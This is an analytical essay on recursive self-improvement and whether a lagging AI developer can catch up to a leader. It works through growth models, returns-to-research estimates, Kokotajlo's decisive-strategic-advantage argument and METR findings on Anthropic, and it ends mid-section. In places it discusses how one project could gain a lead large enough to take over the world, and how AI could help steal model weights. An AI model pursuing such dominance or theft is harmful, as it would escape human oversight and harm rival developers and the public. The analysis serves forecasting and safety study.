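# Can a laggard using the leader's AI catch up during recursive self-improvement?

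## Recursive self-improvement, leaders and laggards

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces their more capable successors, generation after generation. Suppose one company, the leader, has the most capable AI in the world, and another, the laggard, is some months behind. The leader sells access to its AI and the laggard buys it, so both use the same system in the research for their next models. The question is whether the leader then pulls away or the laggard catches up.

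Whether a laggard can catch up depends partly on how much harder each further improvement becomes for the leader. It also depends on how closely the laggard matches the leader in the quality of the AI it is allowed to use and in compute, the processing power used to train models and run experiments. The gap in capability tends to shrink when the laggard is close in both, but it can last or grow if the leader keeps its best AI to itself or has far more compute.

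One intuition is that self-improvement locks in the lead, because whoever enters the loop first gets better AI, which does better research, which yields still better AI. The opposing intuition, known as the fast-follower argument, is that a laggard with the same AI researchers gains ground because it still has the easier improvements ahead of it. Weighing the two requires knowing how the loop works and what exactly it means for the laggard to have the leader's AI.

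### How AI research produces better AI researchers

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good had in mind a single superhuman machine, but the loop that developers run today doesn't require one. In outline, a developer has a model that can help with some research by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Some of those experiments turn up a better training algorithm, better data or a better way of using a trained model. The developer builds these findings into its next model, which is better at helping with research, and then uses that model to help build the one after it.

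Much of this research is fairly mundane. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, describes it as finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing training experiments, and writing the interfaces through which people use a model. A large part of that is software engineering, which AI systems are already good at.

Developers disagree about how much of the loop must run without people to count as recursive self-improvement. Some count any contribution of AI to the next model, while others count only the fully autonomous case, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. In the article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that recursive self-improvement in the weaker sense has gone on for years, since engineers have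 long used one generation of models to write code for the next. The weaker sense is the useful one here because a laggard can gain from the leader's AI as soon as that AI helps at all.

Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily accelerate. Each round adds research ability but also uses up some of the easier discoveries, and progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger than the second. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, says this requires output to more than double when research input doubles. Each doubling then arrives sooner than the one before; otherwise, automation speeds up progress only temporarily. Forethought thought acceleration was about as likely as not even for software alone, and published estimates of the returns to software research, r, lie on both sides of the critical value of 1.

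Recursive self-improvement is also slowed by the work that AI cannot yet do. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and an AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

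### Progress from software and progress from compute

A developer can train a better model by using more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has. Its software level, A, is how much its algorithms, data and methods get out of a fixed amount of compute. Model quality depends roughly on A multiplied by compute, so a developer with a software level of 1 and four units of compute can train about as good a model as a developer with a software level of 4 and one unit.

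Software has improved quickly even with people doing most of the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that an individual laboratory gains about 400% a year in efficiency, which Hyperdimensional treats as a fourfold "compute multiplier". The gains have many sources, including small changes to a model's architecture that help it learn more from the same data.

AI can in principle speed up the supply of compute too, though more slowly. Forethought distinguished a loop in which AI improves software from one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. The loops differ most in their delays. Training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Factories need many months to adopt a new chip design and produce a useful stock of chips, and new factories take years to build.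 Developers can also automate software work first, because it is entirely virtual and they can learn from their own workflows. Forethought guessed that, before reaching physical limits, software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, chip technology by about 6, and chip production by about 5 with the energy available on Earth. These very rough numbers suggest that software alone could carry an intelligence explosion a long way if the returns hold up.

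The leader's AI can immediately help the laggard find better algorithms, but it cannot quickly supply more chips. Software research also needs chips, to run the experiments that separate good ideas from bad ones. If two developers have the same AI researchers, the one with more compute can therefore still do more research.

### The ladder of access

"Using the leader's AI" can mean several things, and they form a rough ladder.

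- With no access at all, the laggard has its own staff and its own AI. It can watch what the leader's products do, which at least proves that the thing is possible.
- With published ideas, it can read the leader's papers and technical reports. It learns some of what worked and has to rebuild it.
- With rented research assistance, it sends tasks to the leader's AI over a paid connection and gets back code, analysis and suggestions. The model stays on machines that the leader controls.
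- With the model weights, it holds the model itself: the very large set of numbers that training has fixed and that determine how the model responds. It can run as many copies as its chips allow, and alter them.
- With the full training recipe, it has the code, the data, the settings and the order of the training stages, together with the knowledge of what failed. Given enough compute it can make the model again, and then try to make a better one.

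A laggard that rents the leader's AI can raise its own software level faster, because the rented AI adds to its research effort. That level is unchanged on the day the contract starts, and the laggard's next model still comes out of its own algorithms, data and chips. The leader sets the price and the limits on use, decides which model to offer, and can end the arrangement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. A laggard that wanted to give its own people the same help would have to pay something on that order for each of them every day.

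A laggard that owns the leader's weights is free of the leader's control over the service, but it still lacks the leader's knowledge of how to train such a model. To run the model, it must know the architecture, which is the layout of the network. But it cannot tell from the weights how the training went, which data the developer discarded, or how many attempts failed first. Asking the model would help only if its training data included documents about how it was made. The laggard could copy much of the model's behaviour by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, but it would still lack the method that produced the behaviour, which it needs to build the next generation. Its copy of the weights would also be out of date once the leader had trained a successor.

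Anthropic seems to value these rungs very differently. It sells the use of Claude, but in November 2026, when outside evaluators wanted to publish what they had learned about its research process, it removed most of the evidence they found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, saying that an exact account of the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also cited commercial secrecy, and he has an interest in making the recipe sound valuable. Still, Anthropic would have little reason to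 guard the recipe if it thought that selling the use of Claude already gave it away.

The AI a laggard can rent may also be worse than the AI the leader uses internally. METR's evaluators found that three unreleased models were behind Anthropic's recent gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable of these models estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People judge their own productivity badly, and a 12-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the modest overall speedup the evaluators measured. But if the comparison between the two models is even roughly right, a laggard whose AI is a few months behind the leader's gets much less help with research.

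### How far the automation has gone

The most direct measures come from the laboratories. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. More than 90% of the work was rated at the level of collaboration or higher, and none reached AL5.

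Anthropic reported on itself and used its own model as both investigator and judge. The index also measures who does the work but doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, and a task that Claude leads may have been quick without Claude.

OpenAI's claim is also self-reported. It says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human one. According to the same post, however, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still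 chose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

Code counts are the weakest evidence because they are so easy to collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what such an increase implies for research output. It does not mean eight times as much research, but if the code is as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried implied that a researcher's effective output had more than doubled. He presented this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree.

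The best new evidence since October has come from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also explains why the 1.9 estimate is fragile. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 when one includes other laboratories' models, and rests largely on tasks with clear right answers. Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic withheld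 much of the evidence behind it.

According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in, and they were not confident in it.

In a stock-market filing of 10 November, Anthropic went further than its September figures and stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for a doubled pace of progress. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier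 it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

This evidence suggests that at the end of 2026 a laggard could rent a fast, capable assistant that still needs direction. A laggard with poor research judgement would get less out of it than the leader does. The need for direction may not last. Amodei wrote on 30 November that building the next model still takes people who step in and understand the work, but that AI might soon manage it alone. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced a delay between rounds of improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days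 before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, while he recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each round takes about three months, Anthropic's wait lengthens it by about 15%, and the recommended wait would nearly double it.

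## Measuring a lead in months and in capability

Suppose the leader's software level is 10, the laggard's is 5, and the laggard will reach 10 in six months. The leader's lead in time is six months, the time the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. Its lead in capability is 2, the current ratio of its software level to the laggard's. Both leads disappear if the laggard draws level, so the same developer is ahead by either measure. But the gap can narrow by one measure without narrowing by the other. When progress speeds up, a laggard can stay the same number of months behind while its AI falls further behind the leader's in capability. It can also gain on the leader in months without getting any closer in capability.

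### Two identical developers

If two developers have the same talent, methods and compute at each stage of their growth, and neither learns from the other, a six-month difference in their starting dates persists. Whatever the leader achieves in its third year, the laggard achieves in its own third year, six months later on the calendar. The laggard's level today is therefore the leader's level of six months ago, however fast the two are improving.

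If A(t) is the leader's software level at time t and the laggard is d months behind, the laggard's level is A(t − d). The lead in time is always d months. The lead in capability is A(t) / A(t − d), the factor by which the leader's software improved over the last d months. If software improves tenfold a year, a leader six months ahead is √10, or about 3.2, times as capable as the laggard. If recursive self-improvement raises the pace to 1,000-fold a year, a leader six months ahead is about 32 times as capable.

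| Software growth per year | Lead in capability if the delay stays at six months | Delay if the lead in capability stays at 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2 | 10 months |
| 10x | 3.2 | 6 months |
| 100x | 10 | 3 months |
| 1,000x | 32 | 2 months |

The 4x row roughly matches Amodei's estimate of what a laboratory gains in a year. The last column gives the break-even point for a laggard. If growth rises from tenfold to 1,000-fold a year, a laggard that was six months behind must get to within two months of the leader to stop the lead in capability from growing. If it cut its delay only to three months, it would halve the lead in time, but the leader's capability would still rise from 3.2 to about 5.6 times the laggard's.

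Diminishing returns, the rising research cost of each further gain, do not change the delay between identical developers. The leader reaches the harder problems first, but the laggard reaches them six months later and takes just as long to solve them. If those problems slow both developers from tenfold to fourfold growth a year, the lead in capability falls from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 2, while the lead in time remains six months. The fast-follower argument therefore has to show that the laggard will make the improvements ahead of it faster than the leader did, not just that they are easier than the ones the leader now faces.

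### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

A lead in months is easy to confuse with a lead in capability, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did so in an argument he later withdrew. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects. He asked whether one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He built a toy model to rebut the common objection that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

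Each project in the model discovers innovations at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own hoard and everything anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most innovations to use, even if its rivals together discover far more. If it also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the second-best project, the gap between them grows. Kokotajlo left out the effect of earlier innovations on the speed of research, and expected that including it would make the gap grow much faster.

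In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing, the front-runner is a year ahead, and some combination of spying, sales and leaks cuts its lead to six months. By then, he wrote, things would be moving so quickly that six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, though the speedup he had assumed gives only 5 to 50 years. He thought it reasonably likely that the front-runner could take over the world at that point.

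In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo wrote that he had made a big mistake by treating a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in clock time. Suppose the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and the laggard has 10. If the laggard gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present total. But if everyone innovates ten times as fast, the laggard gains 300 a year and needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need a lead of 900 ideas, so its lead in time can shrink even while its hoard grows every year.

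The review restates the model so that a project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader starts with more ideas and discovers new ones faster, so its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. If both gain 3 metres per second every second, the front car is 13.5 metres ahead when the rear car sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. The rear car still passes each point on the ramp three seconds after the front one.

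This example uses the same two identical developers but counts ideas instead of software levels. If each idea raises the software level by about the same percentage, a lead of a given number of ideas corresponds to a fixed ratio in capability. But later ideas may be harder to find. When a commenter asked about this, Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't modelled it but doubted that it strongly contradicted the model.

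Kokotajlo considered it more realistic that some projects would share their ideas. In his second case, the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries that everyone can use. He concluded that the lead would grow slightly in ideas but shrink dramatically in clock time.

For example, suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public and 10 its own, while the laggard gains the same 90 and 8 of its own. If the leader is 98 ideas ahead, its lead is one year, because the laggard takes a year to gain that many. Now suppose all research, public and private, goes ten times as fast, so the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and the laggard 980. After a year at this pace, the leader is 118 ideas ahead, about a fifth more than before, but its lead has shrunk to about six weeks, because the laggard now gains 118 ideas in that time.

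The lead in time shrinks because public progress speeds up both developers at the same time. If everyone keeps their discoveries private, the laggard speeds up only after making the discoveries that sped up the leader, so it takes as long as the leader did to get from one level of capability to the next. When most progress is public, the laggard gets through those levels faster than the leader did, because it can use discoveries published since then. Anything else that reaches both developers at once, such as cheaper chips, has a similar effect.

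Kokotajlo inferred that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the 20th century. His conclusion depends heavily on the 90% figure, which he chose for illustration. He also thought progress might be much more concentrated, with perhaps 30% of the important research inside one corporation. A leader that makes more of its progress in private is closer to the case of the identical developers and keeps more of its lead in time.

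### Does the delay stay constant?

Users of LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic, have argued over a graph based on the assumption that leads between competitors stay the same in calendar time even as progress accelerates very steeply. The capability gap between competitors therefore becomes enormous, as in the middle column of the table above. The user who shared the graph considered it an elegant argument that a decisive strategic advantage is likely, particularly in competition between countries. This user also worried that the resulting problems could all arrive in a very short period after AI takes over AI research, and that policymakers had not prepared for it.

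Another user objected that the graph was speculation because it assumed a constant delay. Better AI might make it easier to steal a rival's code, model weights, training data and designs. If AI helps thieves more than defenders, the delay will shrink as AI improves. The critic asked why the factors that keep one country a certain number of months behind another should produce exactly the same delay once far more research happens each month.

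The delay between the identical developers is constant because each one's speed depends only on how far it has got. Real rivals are not identical, and they share some sources of progress, so the delay between them can grow or shrink. Kokotajlo's review lists several things that could lengthen it. A known front-runner attracts talent and investment, may lobby for rules that keep competitors out, and may gain data as more people use its product. The review also says that the delay could shorten because of spying, leaks, defections and the income that a developer gives up when it refuses to sell its innovations.

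Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and successful spying would not speed up by anything like 10 to 100 times, because companies and governments would still consist of people. If so, a fast leader can make discoveries faster than spies can steal them. The critic's example, however, assumes that AI does much of the stealing. Neither had evidence about how the balance between discovery and theft would change, and the question can't be answered from the graph.

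Even without leaks, the delay changes if the laggard has a different amount of compute than the leader had at the same stage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a laggard six months behind a leader that suddenly halts. Research capacity in this model doubles every year as developers add compute. If the laggard learns nothing from the leader and has 71% of its capacity, which is what the leader had six months earlier, it reaches the leader's level in six months, so the delay stays fixed. If the laggard instead has as much capacity as the leader on the same date, it needs only 4.4 months, because it has more compute for the same research than the leader had. By the same reasoning, if the leader kept going and the two stayed equal in compute, the delay would roughly halve every year but never reach zero.

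The measured delay has also varied. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Some of this variation probably comes from the timing of releases, since the measured delay grows by a month every month until the laggard releases a better model. Even so, anyone whose forecast depends on a delay of exactly seven months needs some reason to expect that number to hold when progress is much faster.

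A constant delay is a sensible default assumption for secretive developers that differ mainly in when they started. Under it, an ordinary lead could become a very large lead in capability even if the laggard makes no mistakes. The graph's conclusion fails if the delay shrinks in proportion to the speedup in growth, which the graph doesn't rule out.

### Which lead matters

The lead in capability matters most when the two developers' systems compete directly. A bank might use the laggard's AI to defend its network against an attacker using the leader's AI. If the attack comes today, it doesn't help the bank that the laggard will have an equally good system in six months. Customers choosing between the two products also compare what each can do now.

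The lead in time matters when someone has to act before the laggard reaches the leader's current level. If the leader's newest model can do something dangerous, the lead in time is roughly how long society has to prepare before a second developer can offer the same ability. It also limits how long the leader can delay a release or pause for safety work without losing first place.

Both kinds of lead are relevant to whether one developer could dominate the rest. When a commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that this should depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". He had defined the necessary lead in years, then assumed that fewer years would be enough when progress was faster. If 30 years was once enough, 0.3 years would be enough at 100 times the speed. Those two periods contain the same amount of progress,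 so he was in effect already using a lead in capability.

If the delay is constant, faster progress can turn an ordinary lead of a year into a decisive one. With his correction, in the example with mostly public research, the leader's lead falls from a year to about six weeks, while the lead it needs falls to a tenth of what it was. The leader is therefore only slightly closer to dominance, and an ordinary lead that was far too small before the speedup is still far too small.

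Gan distinguishes two measures of a lead in time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the laggard's present level. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still remain ahead. For the identical developers, both are six months. In his main example, the lag is six months but the catch-up time is 12 months, because the laggard gets 81% of its initial progress from spillover, knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Each month, the laggard makes some progress of its own and absorbs a fixed share of the remaining gap. While the leader keeps moving, there is always more to absorb. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so the laggard absorbs less each month and has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research.

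In the simplest version of Gan's model, G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the laggard's own research and δ is the share of the gap that spillover closes each month. A laggard that has been keeping pace has a lag of G / (a + δG). If the leader halts, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a) / δ. With no spillover, the lag and the catch-up time are equal. When spillover supplies about 80% of the laggard's initial progress, the catch-up time is about double the lag. In that case, a leader that used the lag alone to judge how long it could stop before being caught would underestimate the time by about half.

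The leader would also be wrong to assume that the 12 months would last. Gan considered a pause in which both developers stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. The capability gap stays the same, but a laggard that secretly restarted would catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year into it and 5.7 months after two years. A leader that watched only the capability gap would not notice that it had lost more than half its time to respond. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan inferred the 81% from the assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measuring it. The direction of the change follows from the growth in compute, because a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more compute to use.

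## Why each further improvement costs the leader more

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Once an engineer has removed the largest inefficiency from a training run, the next one is usually smaller or harder to find. The leader has already made more improvements than the laggard, so those that remain are harder on average. The fast-follower argument starts from this low-hanging-fruit premise. But the leader also has better AI to look for the harder improvements. If both developers rely on their own AI, the capability gap shrinks only if the difficulty rises faster than the AI improves.

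### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to the software level A, it reads:

growth rate of A = k × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

A growth rate of 0.5 means that A is rising at 50% per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall speed. The returns to research effort, λ, determine how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Diminishing returns, β, determine how quickly improvements get harder. If λ and β are both 1, a developer that doubles its software level needs twice the research effort to keep growing at the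 same rate, or four times the effort if β is 2 instead.

The evidence that AI research follows this equation is indirect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a theoretical reason to expect it. If each idea improves software by some percentage, and the difficulty of finding ideas varies over orders of magnitude, researchers who work from the easiest ideas to the hardest will get a similar proportional gain from each doubling of the total work done. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades as total production grew. Economic growth also stayed roughly constant in the 20th century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Eth and Davidson consider the equation more plausible than the main alternatives, but they warn that the pattern could be an artefact.

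Now suppose AI does all of a developer's research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software level lets the same chips do twice as much research, so research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes k × A^(λ − β), and progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. The returns to software research, r, are λ divided by β, so the critical value of r is 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four copies write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. In the other version, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last,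 so the first takes two months, the second 1.5 months and the third about 1.1 months. Without some limit, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. The value of r is about 0.6 in the version that slows down and 1.7 in the one that speeds up.

### Two developers with equal compute

Suppose the leader starts at a software level of 10 and the laggard at 1. They have equal compute, neither learns from the other, and each uses only its own AI. With λ and k both set to 1, the equation gives these results:

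| r | Type of growth | Time elapsed | Leader's level | Laggard's level | Lead in capability | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Linear | 9 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 | 9 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 | 27 | 2.7 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 2 | Faster than exponential | 0.5 | 228 | 1.8 | 128 | 1.4 |

When r is 0.5, both developers add one unit to their software level per unit of time. The leader initially grows by 10% and the laggard by 100%, so the lead in capability falls from a factor of 10 to 1.9 by time 9. When r is 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the lead stays at 10. When r is 2, the leader initially grows about 3.2 times as fast as the laggard. The laggard's remaining improvements are easier, but its weaker AI finds them more slowly than the leader's AI finds the harder ones.

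As before, the delay between identical developers stays fixed. When r is 0.5, the laggard reaches 10 at time 9 and 19 at time 18, nine units after the leader in both cases.

Taken literally, the equation with r at 2 makes the leader's software level infinite at time 0.63. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than models borrowed from economics suggest, because the time for each pass through the loop would have to fall rapidly towards zero. Burtsev (2026) includes that delay in his model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI to research by the rate at which research gets harder, and small improvements amplify themselves if this ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 2 and each development cycle takes three months, the effect of a small improvement can at most double every three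 months, however much research the developer does. A leader could still pull far ahead, but more slowly than in the equation, which has no delay.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in human research effort. Eth and Davidson give most weight to Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Over that period, the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability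 problems.

The image-recognition figure covers only training efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought that improvements made after the main training run might double the figure, and that new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess was roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in the historical data had more compute every year. The extra compute let them run more experiments, and each new scale of hardware may have made new discoveries easy.

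Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put numbers on each adjustment:

| Step | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch's image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for slower growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
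| Allow for a fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

To account for the fixed scale of hardware, they used OpenAI's measurement of the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. It gave a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch's nine, so they multiplied r by 9/16. Other steps depend more on judgement. For example, if they had not doubled r to account for capabilities, it would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the conclusion would change from acceleration to slowdown.

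Davidson and Houlden gave r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction. They put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%. That probability is the share of their chosen range that lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it adds no evidence to the median.

At that median, an isolated leader would pull away quite slowly. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, but they assume that half of research progress depends on compute for experiments, which AI cannot multiply. This cuts the effective λ to 0.3. A leader with ten times the laggard's software level would then grow only about 12% faster. By the time the laggard had improved a thousandfold, the lead in capability would have grown from tenfold to about 28-fold. In the earlier example with r at 2, it reached 128-fold before the laggard had doubled. If r is 0.4 and the effective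 λ is still 0.3, the same leader would grow only about a third as fast as the laggard.

Progress can be very fast for a while even when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first doubling of software to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the developer's software still improves about 30-fold in about ten months. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software alone would deliver at least three years of AI progress within one year. They equate three years of recent progress with a thousandfold gain. If that gain took one year, a six-month delay would again mean a 32-fold lead in capability.

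### How strong the loop is now

These estimates assume that doubling the software level doubles research effort. That may be true once AI does all the research, but AI currently does only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

The return to research corresponds to r for research effort of every kind. It is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and compute for experiments. Better algorithms raise capability, which is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Data on training compute imply that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by about 15%,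 because 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, which is enough to double efficiency again.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling the software level raises research effort by only about half. The strength of the whole loop is then roughly 0.6. If two isolated developers each had a loop of that strength, the lead in capability would shrink, as in the example where r is 0.5.

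Even 9% may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of only about 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself.

The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, calculating that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger. He pointed to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, whereas METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had the same rate on benchmark coding tasks of three hours. The result for July was close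 to the average for the first seven months of the year, although OpenAI's models had presumably improved. These figures are only indirect evidence of the loop's strength, because an assistant that often needs help can still greatly increase a researcher's output.

Other data could move the estimate in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort only triples, the return to research is then about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no data on how much developers spend on AI research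 assistance.

They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This fits with reports from Anthropic's staff that they were about twice as productive with an unreleased model as with Mythos 5. If the two models are less than five points apart, the reported gain is more than 15% per point. But total research effort depends on compute as well as on productivity at individual tasks.

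METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising at nearly twice the earlier rate. Anthropic commissioned the report, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But even if the finding is right, it doesn't establish the value of r, because a sudden increase in research effort would speed up progress whatever r is. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices a speedup. A more informative test would be whether progress keeps accelerating when staff and compute stop growing.

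An estimate for one company can also understate the strength of the loop across the industry. In Burtsev's model, sharing improvements can make a group of developers self-amplifying even when no single member is. For example, if two developers each have a loop strength of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from the other's, their combined strength is 1.1, although neither could sustain acceleration alone.

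### Whether smarter researchers find new easy ideas

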